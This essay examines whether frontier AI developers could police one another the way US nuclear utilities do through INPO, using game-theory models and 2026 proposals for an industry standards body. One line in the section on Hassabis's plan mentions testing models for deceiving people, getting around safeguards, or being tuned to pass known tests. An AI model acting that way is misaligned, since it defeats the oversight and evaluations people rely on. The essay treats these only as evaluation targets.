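# Shared Fate and Industry Self-Regulation: Whether AI Developers Meet the Conditions

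## The shared-fate argument and the nuclear industry it comes from

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry make their own rules, with or without penalties for breaking them. It often fails because a firm can benefit from its rivals' precautions without paying for its own, which economists call free riding. The usual explanation for the cases that worked is shared fate, meaning that an accident at one firm would damage all the others, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. The standard example is nuclear power in the United States, where the utilities set up their own safety inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Writers on AI now cite that example when they ask whether the companies building the most capable models could police one another.

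The accident happened on March 28, 1979, at a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve in the second reactor's cooling system stuck open, the operators made things worse, and part of the core melted. Nobody was hurt, and the gas that escaped gave local residents no detectable dose above background radiation, but the reactor was a total loss. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012, chapter "Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies") reviews the inquiries. The valve problem had occurred eleven times before, and the plants that knew about it had not told the others. Many utility executives had treated a nuclear plant like any other power station, watching its output and leaving its operation to subordinates.

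Other utilities suffered too. Electric utility stocks fell as a group, and the American nuclear industry stopped expanding for three decades. One executive summed up the lesson as "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", a licensee being a company with a federal licence to run a reactor. It is not certain who said it. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, credit INPO's founding chairman. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, credit Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, speaking to his fellow nuclear chief executives. Both cite the same page of Rees (1994), *Hostages of Each Other*, a book that took its title from the remark and remains the main account of what the industry did next.

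### How INPO works

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes INPO because it wanted to know whether oil companies could copy it after the 2010 spill. The commission dates INPO's creation to December 1979, two months after the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island called on the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". (Blandford and May put its creation only two weeks after the accident.) INPO is a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Around 2010 it had about 400 employees, some 60 of them on long loan from the utilities, and a yearly budget of $99 million. Each utility contributed according to the number of reactors it owned. INPO paid industry salaries, which a government agency can rarely do, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

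Plant evaluations are the core of INPO's work. At the time of the oil spill inquiry, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team has about 20 people, of whom a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other utilities who join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data the site has sent ahead and two weeks at the plant, where they watch, among other things, how the operators handle a simulated emergency. They then take another week or two to write the report and review it with INPO's president. INPO deliberately avoids checklists because its staff think a plant can satisfy every item and still be badly run. The plant's managers respond with a list of what they will fix. Anything useful to other plants goes onto a private website without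 the site's name.

INPO then grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, 40 to 50 percent got a 2, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 means serious operating problems and leads to a shutdown; INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

The public never sees INPO's grades. But at a conference each year, usually in November, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all the utilities and tells them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it then and there. Executives with weak plants usually describe what they are doing to improve them, and the others may offer to lend them staff. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1 in front of everyone. A former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

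Low grades also cost utilities money. The utilities insure their plants against on-site losses, such as damage and decontamination, with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL's staff can visit INPO's office at least once a year to read the grades, though they get no copies, and NEIL charges well-run sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would probably discuss whether to cover it at all. No utility had tried to leave. Blandford and May write that financial analysts also use INPO's ratings to judge utility stocks, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings being secret.

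INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and runs its own inspections. INPO officials meet with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and they notify it when they find serious problems at a particular plant. A former NRC official told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that the agency has also given INPO some of its authority over training in operations and maintenance.

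The Peach Bottom case established INPO's reputation. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Philadelphia Electric plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, without success. Its concerns then led the NRC to order the plant shut. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting, a panel of industry people convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Trout (2025), drawing on Rees, writes more bluntly in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that INPO brought about the firings by leaking damaging information to the NRC. In both accounts, peer pressure was not enough without an agency that could close the plant.

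INPO took time to build its standing. According to slides hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

The results look good, but it is hard to tell whether INPO caused them. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since. Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Taylor and Wolak report that American reactors produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. But that share began rising before INPO existed, and the NRC was also changing its rules after the accident. Major accidents are so rare that their absence is weak evidence about any one safeguard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, has at times faulted both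 INPO and the NRC for going easy on some plants, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can judge it impartially. The oil spill commission concluded cautiously that INPO "does appear to have helped".

### Self-regulation, industry enforcement and supervised bodies

People in this debate tend to conflate three arrangements, of which self-regulation is the broadest. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) defines it as "the provision of public goods beyond that required by law" and distinguishes what firms do jointly from what one firm does alone. On that definition, a published code of conduct would count if firms followed it and it required more of them than the law does.

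Industry enforcement is narrower. A body run by the industry inspects firms and punishes those that fall short. INPO does this, although its formal punishments are mild: a bad grade shown to the firm's peers, a higher insurance premium, and, as a last resort, a report to the NRC. Many industries would face legal risk if they did even this much because, as Barnett and King point out, antitrust law often forbids a central industry body to control and sanction its members.

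A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a private industry body that writes rules for its members and enforces them. If the SRO is supervised, a government agency can approve, change or overturn its rules and penalties. Lawfare traces this supervised model back nearly a century in American finance, where the brokerage industry's FINRA is the present example. INPO does not quite fit the model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes an agreement under which the NRC can monitor INPO's programme and supply sanctions, which fall on the plants rather than on INPO. This gives the NRC less control than it would have if it could rewrite INPO's standards.

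### The three conditions, and who states them

The shared-fate argument, as people now apply it to AI, has three conditions. An accident at one firm must harm every firm in the industry. The industry should have many firms. Its technology should be stable, so that inspectors know what good practice looks like and this year's lessons still hold next year. No single work discussed here states all three conditions, and some have much stronger support than others.

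The first condition comes from Rees, though nuclear executives had stated it before him. He described the industry as uniting against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Barnett and King later turned the idea into a general theory. Firms in one industry make similar things in similar ways, so bad news about one firm is some evidence about the others, and outsiders who cannot tell careful firms from careless ones punish them all. The loss that one firm causes the others in this way is called a spillover.

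Rees did not think a common danger was enough by itself. He called the system "communitarian regulation", and gave one chapter to "industrial morality" and the next to "communal pressure". His idea is roughly that INPO changed what nuclear managers expected of themselves and each other. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, extended this into a general defence of self-regulation. They argued that economists had ignored it because they looked at individuals rather than groups, and that regulation scholars had dismissed it too early. They examined five aspects of it, including industrial morality, outside pressure, and the role of the state and third parties. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout reduces their explanation of the nuclear case to three factors, of which only the second is shared fate: peer pressure, a public trust so fragile that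 firms in effect share liability, and a perennial threat of government action.

The condition about numbers has no clear source. It is absent from Trout's summary of Gunningham and Rees and from the five reasons for INPO's success given by James Ellis, a former president of INPO: the engagement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) suggests the opposite, listing a small field or industry among the factors that make self-governance more likely. That finding rests on six historical cases and concerns whether such efforts start, so it does not settle whether they work better among few firms or many. The nuclear case does not fully support either view. Its twenty-six utilities outnumber the leading AI companies, but they are few enough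 for all their chief executives to meet in one room, as INPO's method requires.

Stable technology has somewhat better support. The oil spill commission noted that American nuclear power had a limited number of fixed sites and a small number of known designs, and gave this as a reason why oil companies could not simply copy INPO. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, had told the commission that his industry was always moving to new places and bringing in new technology. The commission thought the model needed changing for this reason, but still recommended that the oil industry build a version of it. Stable technology also combines two properties that an industry could have separately. Reactors were alike, which let an inspector from one plant judge another, and they changed slowly, which kept the inspector's knowledge current.

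INPO now faces this problem. Dozens of companies, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor, and Camacho reports that several are reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, one was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit because nobody yet knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Most of these firms have yet to run a plant, and several say they may join later, so this is only an early sign. Still, these newcomers would share the industry's fate as fully as any utility, and so far that has not persuaded them to join.

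### What the conditions leave out

Even if all three conditions are right, they leave out features of the nuclear industry that may matter as much. The utilities hardly competed. The Cato Institute's *Can Nuclear Power Compete* describes how they accepted regulation in return for local monopolies. A utility in Michigan therefore lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania run its reactor better. Antitrust law was also less of an obstacle for regulated utilities than it would be for oil companies, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* observed. Taylor and Wolak add that because revenues were regulated, a plant owner who cut corners could gain little and lose a lot. They thought this protection was weakening by 2012, because two decades of change in the electricity business had begun to put safety in conflict with firms' finances, as happens in banking.

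The nuclear industry also has a government regulator, the NRC, which had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion when Taylor and Wolak wrote, and which can take away a plant's licence. According to Trout, Gunningham and Rees considered the threat of more regulation crucial to keeping self-regulation going. Blandford and May call a competent, well-funded and independent regulator necessary but not sufficient for safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that the NRC's backing may be why INPO did better than the chemical industry's voluntary programme. If so, some of what people credit to shared fate is due to government regulation.

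The industry had also just had a disaster. Trout points out that in 1975 Congress had already made reactor owners share the cost of a major accident by requiring each of them to contribute after it happened. This law gave the owners a shared fate, but it did not lead them to create INPO. Officials later told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" in those years. The utilities faced a common danger for years but organized against it only after an accident, which may discourage anyone who hopes that an industry will act before its first catastrophe.

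Lastly, the public could do without nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak stress that electricity has other sources, so a government can shut every reactor after an accident. Several European governments decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks did not fear that governments would shut down their whole industry, because governments regard finance as essential. How much one firm's accident harms the others therefore depends partly on whether society can punish the whole industry without losing something it needs.

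### The frontier developers

People now apply this argument to the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are at the front. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the heads of all three favour some national oversight of the strongest models, and that one of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, favours a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Which other companies count as frontier developers is a matter of judgment. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (early 2025) listed new or updated safety policies from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. Adding Anthropic makes eight. The number is therefore between three and about eight, compared with INPO's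 26 utilities. The developers also have existing measures to build on, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) lists voluntary commitments to the White House, testing by a federal centre before release, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The developers also have a safety consortium, the Frontier Model Forum. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew lessons for it from nuclear power and aviation, and argued that such voluntary bodies can do useful work. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks that frontier AI faces dangers like those of Three Mile Island, but that the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. The utilities that built INPO had local monopolies, ran familiar machines and were motivated by a reactor meltdown. The few AI developers compete fiercely,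 and their systems change from year to year. The question is whether they already meet the conditions for policing one another, fail them, or could meet them if the law changed what each stands to lose.

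## How the conditions are supposed to make rivals police one another

Shared fate alone does not make a firm careful, because a firm deciding how much to spend on safety considers what an accident would cost it and ignores its rivals' losses. But those losses give the rivals a reason to inspect the firm and punish it for neglecting safety. The argument therefore depends on the rivals finding policing worth the trouble and being able to impose punishments that hurt the firm.

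### An illustration with assumed numbers

A small model shows how the step works. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for AI or any other industry.

Suppose an industry has *n* identical firms. In each period a firm can save an amount *g* by cutting safety, which raises its chance of an accident by *p*. An accident costs that firm *A* and each of its *n* − 1 rivals *B*, the spillover. A firm that considers only its own profit cuts safety if *g* > *pA*. The *n* firms together lose money from the cut if *p*(*A* + (*n* − 1)*B*) > *g*. When both inequalities hold, each firm cuts safety even though the firms together would pay to prevent it.

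Suppose there are six firms, and *g* is $200 million, *p* is 1 percent, *A* is $5 billion and *B* is $4 billion. The firm's own expected loss is 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, so it cuts and expects to gain $150 million on balance. The expected loss to all six is 1 percent of $25 billion (*A* + 5*B*), or $250 million, so the group ends up $50 million worse off. A larger spillover *B* would increase the group's loss but not change the firm's choice, which depends only on whether *g* > *pA*.

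Suppose the six firms hire inspectors, who detect a cut with probability *q* and impose a penalty. To deter the firm, the penalty must be at least (*g* − *pA*)/*q*, which is $300 million if inspectors catch half of all cuts and $1.5 billion if they catch one in ten. The lower detection rate represents an industry whose technology changes so fast that inspectors can seldom tell a sensible saving from a dangerous one, which is why the condition about stable technology matters. The firms in such an industry want enforcement just as much, but they need a penalty five times as large.

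Whether enforcement pays also depends on the number of firms. With three firms, an accident costs the industry $13 billion, so a cut has an expected cost of $130 million. That is less than the $200 million the cut saves, so the firms do better by letting one another cut. With these numbers, enforcement starts to pay at five firms, where the expected cost of a cut is $210 million, compared with $170 million at four.

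That result depends on holding *B* fixed at $4 billion per rival. If an accident instead wiped out $20 billion of the rivals' value however many there were, two rivals would lose $10 billion each, the group's expected loss would still be $250 million, and three firms would want enforcement as much as six would. So the model supports the condition about numbers only if each additional firm adds to the total at stake, which may not be true in an industry of a few very large firms.

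Lastly, suppose the firms are racing for a prize of $100 billion, and cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning by two percentage points. That extra chance is worth $2 billion, which raises the temptation to cut from $150 million to $2.15 billion. The penalty must now be at least $4.3 billion if inspectors catch half of all cuts, and $21.5 billion if they catch one in ten. The group still gains from enforcement, because a cut only shifts the chance of winning from one firm to another and still leaves the six of them $50 million poorer. They would all like an enforcer, but it might have to threaten a penalty of more than four times what an accident would cost the offender.

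### Who pays for the inspectors

Each firm would also like the others to pay for the inspecting. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, made this the central problem of group behaviour, challenging social scientists' general assumption that people with a common interest would act on it. He pointed out that if everyone in a group enjoys a benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it, each will prefer to leave the cost to the others. He concluded that a large group of self-interested members will do nothing for its common good unless someone coerces them or separately rewards those who contribute. The cheaper insurance that well-run nuclear plants get is a reward of this kind.

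Small groups have a better chance of getting their common good. Olson's rule is that a group will probably get it if one member's share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, because that member would gain even by paying for everything. In the model, if all six firms go from cutting safety to not cutting it, each gains $50 million and the group gains $300 million. One firm would therefore fund the inspectors alone if they cost less than $50 million. If they cost $200 million, the group would still gain by hiring them, but several firms would have to contribute, and each would have a reason not to.

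Even a small group tends to provide too little of a shared good, since each member stops contributing once contributing more would no longer benefit it, and ignores what more would do for the others. The largest member usually contributes more than its share. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries pay so much of NATO's costs.

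His theory is in tension with the condition about numbers. With more firms, an industry may have more to lose from an accident, but each firm's share is smaller and its temptation to free ride on the others is stronger. Lenox describes a partial solution, drawn from work by Segerson and Dawson. A programme may survive some free riding if enough firms join because they expect it to collapse without them and think that government regulation would then cost them more than membership does.

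Olson also saw that firms in a market differ from members of an ordinary association. A lobbying group welcomes new members because they help pay for it, whereas a firm would rather see its competitors leave so that it can take their customers. Firms with a shared fate are in both positions, because a rival's accident damages their reputation but may also send them the rival's business. In the model, *B* is the damage minus the value of the captured business. If the captured business is worth more than the damage, *B* is negative and the rivals have no reason to prevent the accident.

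### Punishing one another by returning the favour

Firms that deal with each other year after year may not need fines, because they can threaten to stop being careful themselves if a rival does. The table shows what one of the six firms can expect in a single period without a race, compared with what it could expect if all six were careful.

| | The other five are careful | The other five cut safety |
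|---|---|---|
| **The firm is careful** | 0 | −$200 million |
| **The firm cuts safety** | +$150 million | −$50 million |

The firm is $150 million better off if it cuts, whatever the others do. If all six cut, each saves $200 million but expects to lose $50 million from its own accidents and $200 million from its rivals'. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each player leaves all of them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats Olson's problem as the same game with many players.

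Cutting safety can become unprofitable when firms face the same choice repeatedly. Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* describes the "grim strategy", which is to cooperate until any player cheats and then never cooperate again. If the other five firms follow it, a firm that cuts safety gains $150 million now and loses $50 million in every later period. The present value of those losses depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar due next period. Together they are worth $50 million × δ/(1 − δ), which reaches $150 million when δ is 0.75, so a less patient firm, with a lower δ, would still cut safety.

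With the race, the temptation is $2.15 billion. The later loss is still $50 million a period, because once every firm cuts, none has an edge in the race. Cooperation now requires a discount factor of about 0.98.

Unlike in a single round, the spillover here affects the firm's own choice. If *B* were $5 billion, a collapse of cooperation would cost each firm $100 million a period instead of $50 million, and without the race a discount factor of 0.6 would be enough to sustain cooperation. Shared fate can therefore restrain firms directly, but only if they expect to keep dealing with one another.

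A chance that the game will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose a firm values next year's dollar at 95 cents and sees a 20 percent chance each year that the rivalry will end. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, just enough to sustain cooperation when there is no race. With the race, even a perfectly patient firm would cut if the chance of the rivalry ending were much above 2 percent a year.

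Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the players know which round will be the last. Rasmusen works through a prisoner's dilemma with twenty rounds. Both players cheat in the twentieth because no later rounds remain in which cooperation could be rewarded. Both know this in the nineteenth, so cooperating then cannot earn them anything later, and they cheat in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so neither player ever cooperates.

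This happens even if the players do not know exactly when the game will stop, as long as they know it will be over by a certain date. The most time that could remain then shrinks as that date approaches. A constant chance of ending does less harm because, however long the game has lasted, the players can expect it to continue for as long as they could at the start.

It therefore matters whether firms in a race expect it to end. If they all believe that somebody will have won for good by 2030, the threat of losing future cooperation won't restrain them in the last year before then, and so it won't restrain them in earlier years either. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, called the case for a definite endpoint in AI speculative. They thought AI companies might instead be in a perpetual race to stay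 ahead, which would leave room for cooperation. But they warned that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game with only one round.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In game theory, the "folk theorem" holds that when players are patient enough, almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable, including one in which everybody cheats for ever. The grim strategy would also work very badly in an industry, because a single lapse or false alarm would end all cooperation. The other firms would then punish the offender by making their own products more dangerous, whereas a fine falls on the offender itself.

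### How some communities have done it

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without destroying them. The users, not an outside authority, enforced the rules from day to day, often with surprisingly light penalties.

Her best figures come from Castellón, an irrigated district in Spain, where books of fines survive from the fifteenth century. They list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. About 1,000 farmers took turns at the water, and each had roughly 25 chances a year to steal some. That makes 25,000 opportunities, against about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 percent. The guards surely missed some thefts, but even if the true figure were four times as high, the farmers would have refrained from stealing about 97 times in 100. Most fines were no more than a few pennies.

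A fine of a few pennies could hardly have stopped a farmer whose crop was dying. Ostrom's explanation, which builds on Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, is that most people will keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it too, because nobody wants to be the "sucker" who obeys while the neighbours cheat. Visible enforcement therefore reassures those who comply as well as deterring those who are tempted to cheat. If this is right, the model overstates how large a penalty must be in a community whose members care about their standing and want the arrangement to last.

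Enforcement looks like another chance to free ride, because punishing a neighbour takes time and loses goodwill, while the benefit goes to the whole community. Ostrom found that good rules made it easy to watch others. A farmer waiting for his turn was already near the canal and could see whether the man before him was taking too long. Some rules also rewarded enforcers. Guards in the Spanish districts kept part of the fines, and the "detectives" who patrolled common land in some Japanese villages could demand cash and sake from trespassers. By watching, people also learned whether their neighbours were complying, which they needed to know before deciding whether to keep complying themselves. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work, many people in her later laboratory experiments were willing to spend their own money to punish free riders.

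These findings are consistent with Olson's argument. Ostrom later recalled that it had become known as the "zero contribution thesis", but Olson had made exceptions for small groups and for groups with some means of coercion, and the communities she studied fit one or both. The findings also show that a group's members can supply the coercion themselves.

Firms may find this harder than farmers did. Ostrom's farmers worked the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, so they had reason to value the future. They did not differ greatly in wealth or skill. They could also keep outsiders away from the resource, which Ostrom thought essential because people who expect newcomers to take the benefit have little reason to hold back. An industry that anyone can enter, and whose leaders may be gone in ten years, has few of these advantages. It can still copy the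 farmers' way of monitoring one another with little effort, as the nuclear industry does when it lends its engineers to INPO as inspectors.

Ostrom drew up eight "design principles" for lasting institutions, including monitors who answer to the users and penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences. She called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. She also picked these cases because they had survived, so they show that self-policing can last for centuries, but not that it usually does.

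### Where the spillover comes from

The model assumes that one firm's accident hurts the others. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) offers an explanation: shared reputations arise when outsiders know only part of a member's past and use the group's past to guess the rest. If outsiders saw everything each member had done, they would judge each on its own record and the group's reputation would not matter, while if they saw nothing, no member would gain by behaving well.

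Tirole's main example is corruption. Employers in his model decide whether to trust a worker with a valuable task, knowing only part of the worker's record. He then supposes that corruption becomes unusually tempting for one period and workers give in. Those workers now have records of corruption, so they have less to gain from honesty and stay corrupt. Employers cannot tell them from newcomers, so they distrust the newcomers too. If the older workers leave slowly enough, the newcomers gain nothing from honesty for years and become corrupt in turn. The bad reputation therefore lasts even after all the workers who caused it have left. A single honest period does not restore trust, because employers need to see a longer run of good behaviour first.

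Barnett and King extended this idea from people in a group to firms in an industry. They call an industry's shared reputation an intangible commons, which all the firms use and any one of them can damage. Lenox adds that a careful firm can rarely escape the shared reputation by publishing its own safety record, since outsiders have nothing to compare it with and activists may use the data against the firm that released it.

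This makes the spillover depend on outsiders being unable to tell firms apart. If they learn to, a careless firm bears more of the loss from its own accident and its rivals bear less. In the model, *A* rises and *B* falls. Firms then have more reason to be careful and less reason to police each other. An industry body that published reliable safety grades might therefore weaken the shared fate that led firms to create it, though the public could still be safer.

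Tirole's theory also suggests that an accident may not lead an industry to reform. In his model, once outsiders distrust the industry, firms no longer gain from good conduct and so have less reason to behave well, whereas the shared-fate argument supposes that they will work to restore a damaged common reputation. Firms can avoid this outcome if they act together and can prove they have changed, but they have fewer ways to do so than an employer has. An employer can protect its name by dismissing a bad worker, but a firm expelled from a trade association stays in the industry, and outsiders may go on blaming every firm for what it does.

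*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the law and economics of the subject, reports Gehrig and Jost's prediction that enforcement by an industry body should work where the body can monitor cheaply, there are few local markets, and customers move easily between suppliers. Cheap monitoring is close to the condition about stable technology. The prediction does not require a large number of firms.

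### Five factors for AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield brought this kind of reasoning to AI. They use a table like the one above, with two companies that can each "cooperate" by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work or "defect" by letting it slip. Five things make a company more likely to cooperate:

- *High trust*: it is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: it expects more from mutual cooperation.
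- *Low exposure*: it expects to lose less if it cooperates and the other does not.
- *Low advantage*: it expects to gain less by defecting while the other cooperates.
- *Shared downside*: it expects a worse result if both defect.

Shared fate increases both the shared downside and the exposure of a firm that stays careful while the others cut safety. If *B* rises from $4 billion to $5 billion, the result when all six firms cut falls from −$50 million to −$100 million, and the result for a lone careful firm falls from −$200 million to −$250 million. Both fall by $50 million, so cutting remains $150 million better than not cutting. Trust makes no difference in a single round either, for the same reason. Shared fate and trust begin to matter when the firms meet repeatedly and a lapse in one round can end cooperation in later ones.

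The race is more harmful because it changes both exposure and advantage. A firm that cuts alone now gains $2.15 billion. If its five rivals cut while it stays careful, and each gains two points of chance at the prize, taken evenly from the other firms, the careful firm loses two points of its own chance and ends up $2.2 billion worse off. If everyone cuts, the firm still ends up $50 million worse off. That shared downside is as large as before, but it is now tiny compared with the gain from cutting alone or the loss from being the only careful firm.

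Askell and her co-authors expected the problem to be worst when the leading companies are close together, since a small gain in speed can then change who is ahead. Disagreement about the danger also makes it worse. A company that thinks the risk is low sees little harm in cutting corners, and a more cautious rival that expects this fears being left behind. They did not assume that a race was inevitable. Later entrants to a market sometimes do better than the pioneers, and speed matters less in those markets. They also noted that their one-round table probably makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies interact repeatedly.

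### What the model omits

The largest omission is harm to the public, since *A* and *B* include only losses to firms. Suppose an accident would also do $30 billion of damage to people who could never recover it, adding $300 million to the expected cost of each cut. The firms would ignore that cost. In the case with three firms, each cut gains them $70 million together, while the public's expected loss is $300 million. Even a perfectly run industry body would allow the cut, because self-policing can at best bring firms to the level of safety that suits the industry.

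Firms may also be unable to pay for accidents or penalties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that a company that can lose no more than it can pay will give too little weight to catastrophes. A firm worth $3 billion cannot lose $5 billion in an accident, so its own expected loss is $30 million instead of $50 million, and it is more tempted to cut safety. It also cannot pay a $21.5 billion penalty. If inspectors catch one cut in ten, the firm faces an expected penalty of at most $300 million, against a temptation of more than $2 billion in the race.

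A richer firm could leave. Lenox observes that members of a voluntary programme must accept their own punishment, so the penalty cannot exceed what membership is worth to them. He also expects that, without a real penalty, careless firms will join to hide behind the reputation of careful ones, and members who feel protected will relax their efforts.

In the model, firms also know when they are cutting safety, but with a new technology they may not. A company can underinvest in safety because nobody yet understands the danger, and rivals may honestly disagree about whether it has broken an agreement. Unsure inspectors will sometimes punish careful firms too, which makes very large penalties hard to defend. Fast-changing technology therefore weakens self-regulation more than the model's lower detection rate would indicate.

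Finally, the model assumes that the industry body will faithfully promote safety. Ogus reviews a long literature on bodies that used their powers to keep out competitors or raise prices. After adjusting for training costs and similar factors, researchers found unusually high earnings among American and British lawyers, dentists and others whose professions controlled entry, though the results for architects and several medical professions were less clear. A safety body run by the leading firms could also keep out competitors by writing standards that only those firms can afford to meet.

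## The case for and against AI developers policing themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would run without government oversight. They originally wanted, in the summer of 2026, a body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise, but they turned to the unsupervised version when that effort stalled in Washington. Supporters have therefore mostly defended a supervised body, while critics now have an unsupervised one to argue against.

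### From Google's framework to the Standards Authority

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, modelled on FINRA and on the body that writes reliability rules for the American power grid. Such organisations make binding rules for their members, subject to a government agency's "ultimate veto". Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google suggested starting with models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, then switching to a test of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon of mass destruction. FARO could pay market salaries, as INPO does, and its staff could hold security clearances.

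FARO would begin by checking procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire outside auditors once a year to check whether it had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had done so. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could plan its corrections before they finished their report, which would go to FARO in confidence. These audits would be much gentler than an INPO inspection, and the plan has no equivalent of INPO's annual meeting of chief executives. Google left it unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

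Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more demanding plan on July 14. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that developers submit their models to a standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write tests that developers had never seen, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority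 on its board and hoped it would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Developers had a practical reason to want settled rules. In June an export-control order had led Anthropic to disable its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis's rivals welcomed his plan. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling it "thoughtful", Elon Musk "a good starting point", and Jack Clark of Anthropic "excellent". But they disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that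 could, from its first day, block a release, like the one that oversees aviation. Altman wanted an American-led international forum modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear programmes.

The Trump administration had a similar plan. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. It would have given both Wall Street, which feared AI-driven cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and the president had not yet seen it. It was still unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do about companies such as OpenAI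 and Anthropic, whose shares did not trade publicly.

In early August the White House settled for a voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, under which the government can review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order for a supervised industry body then failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meanwhile, President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

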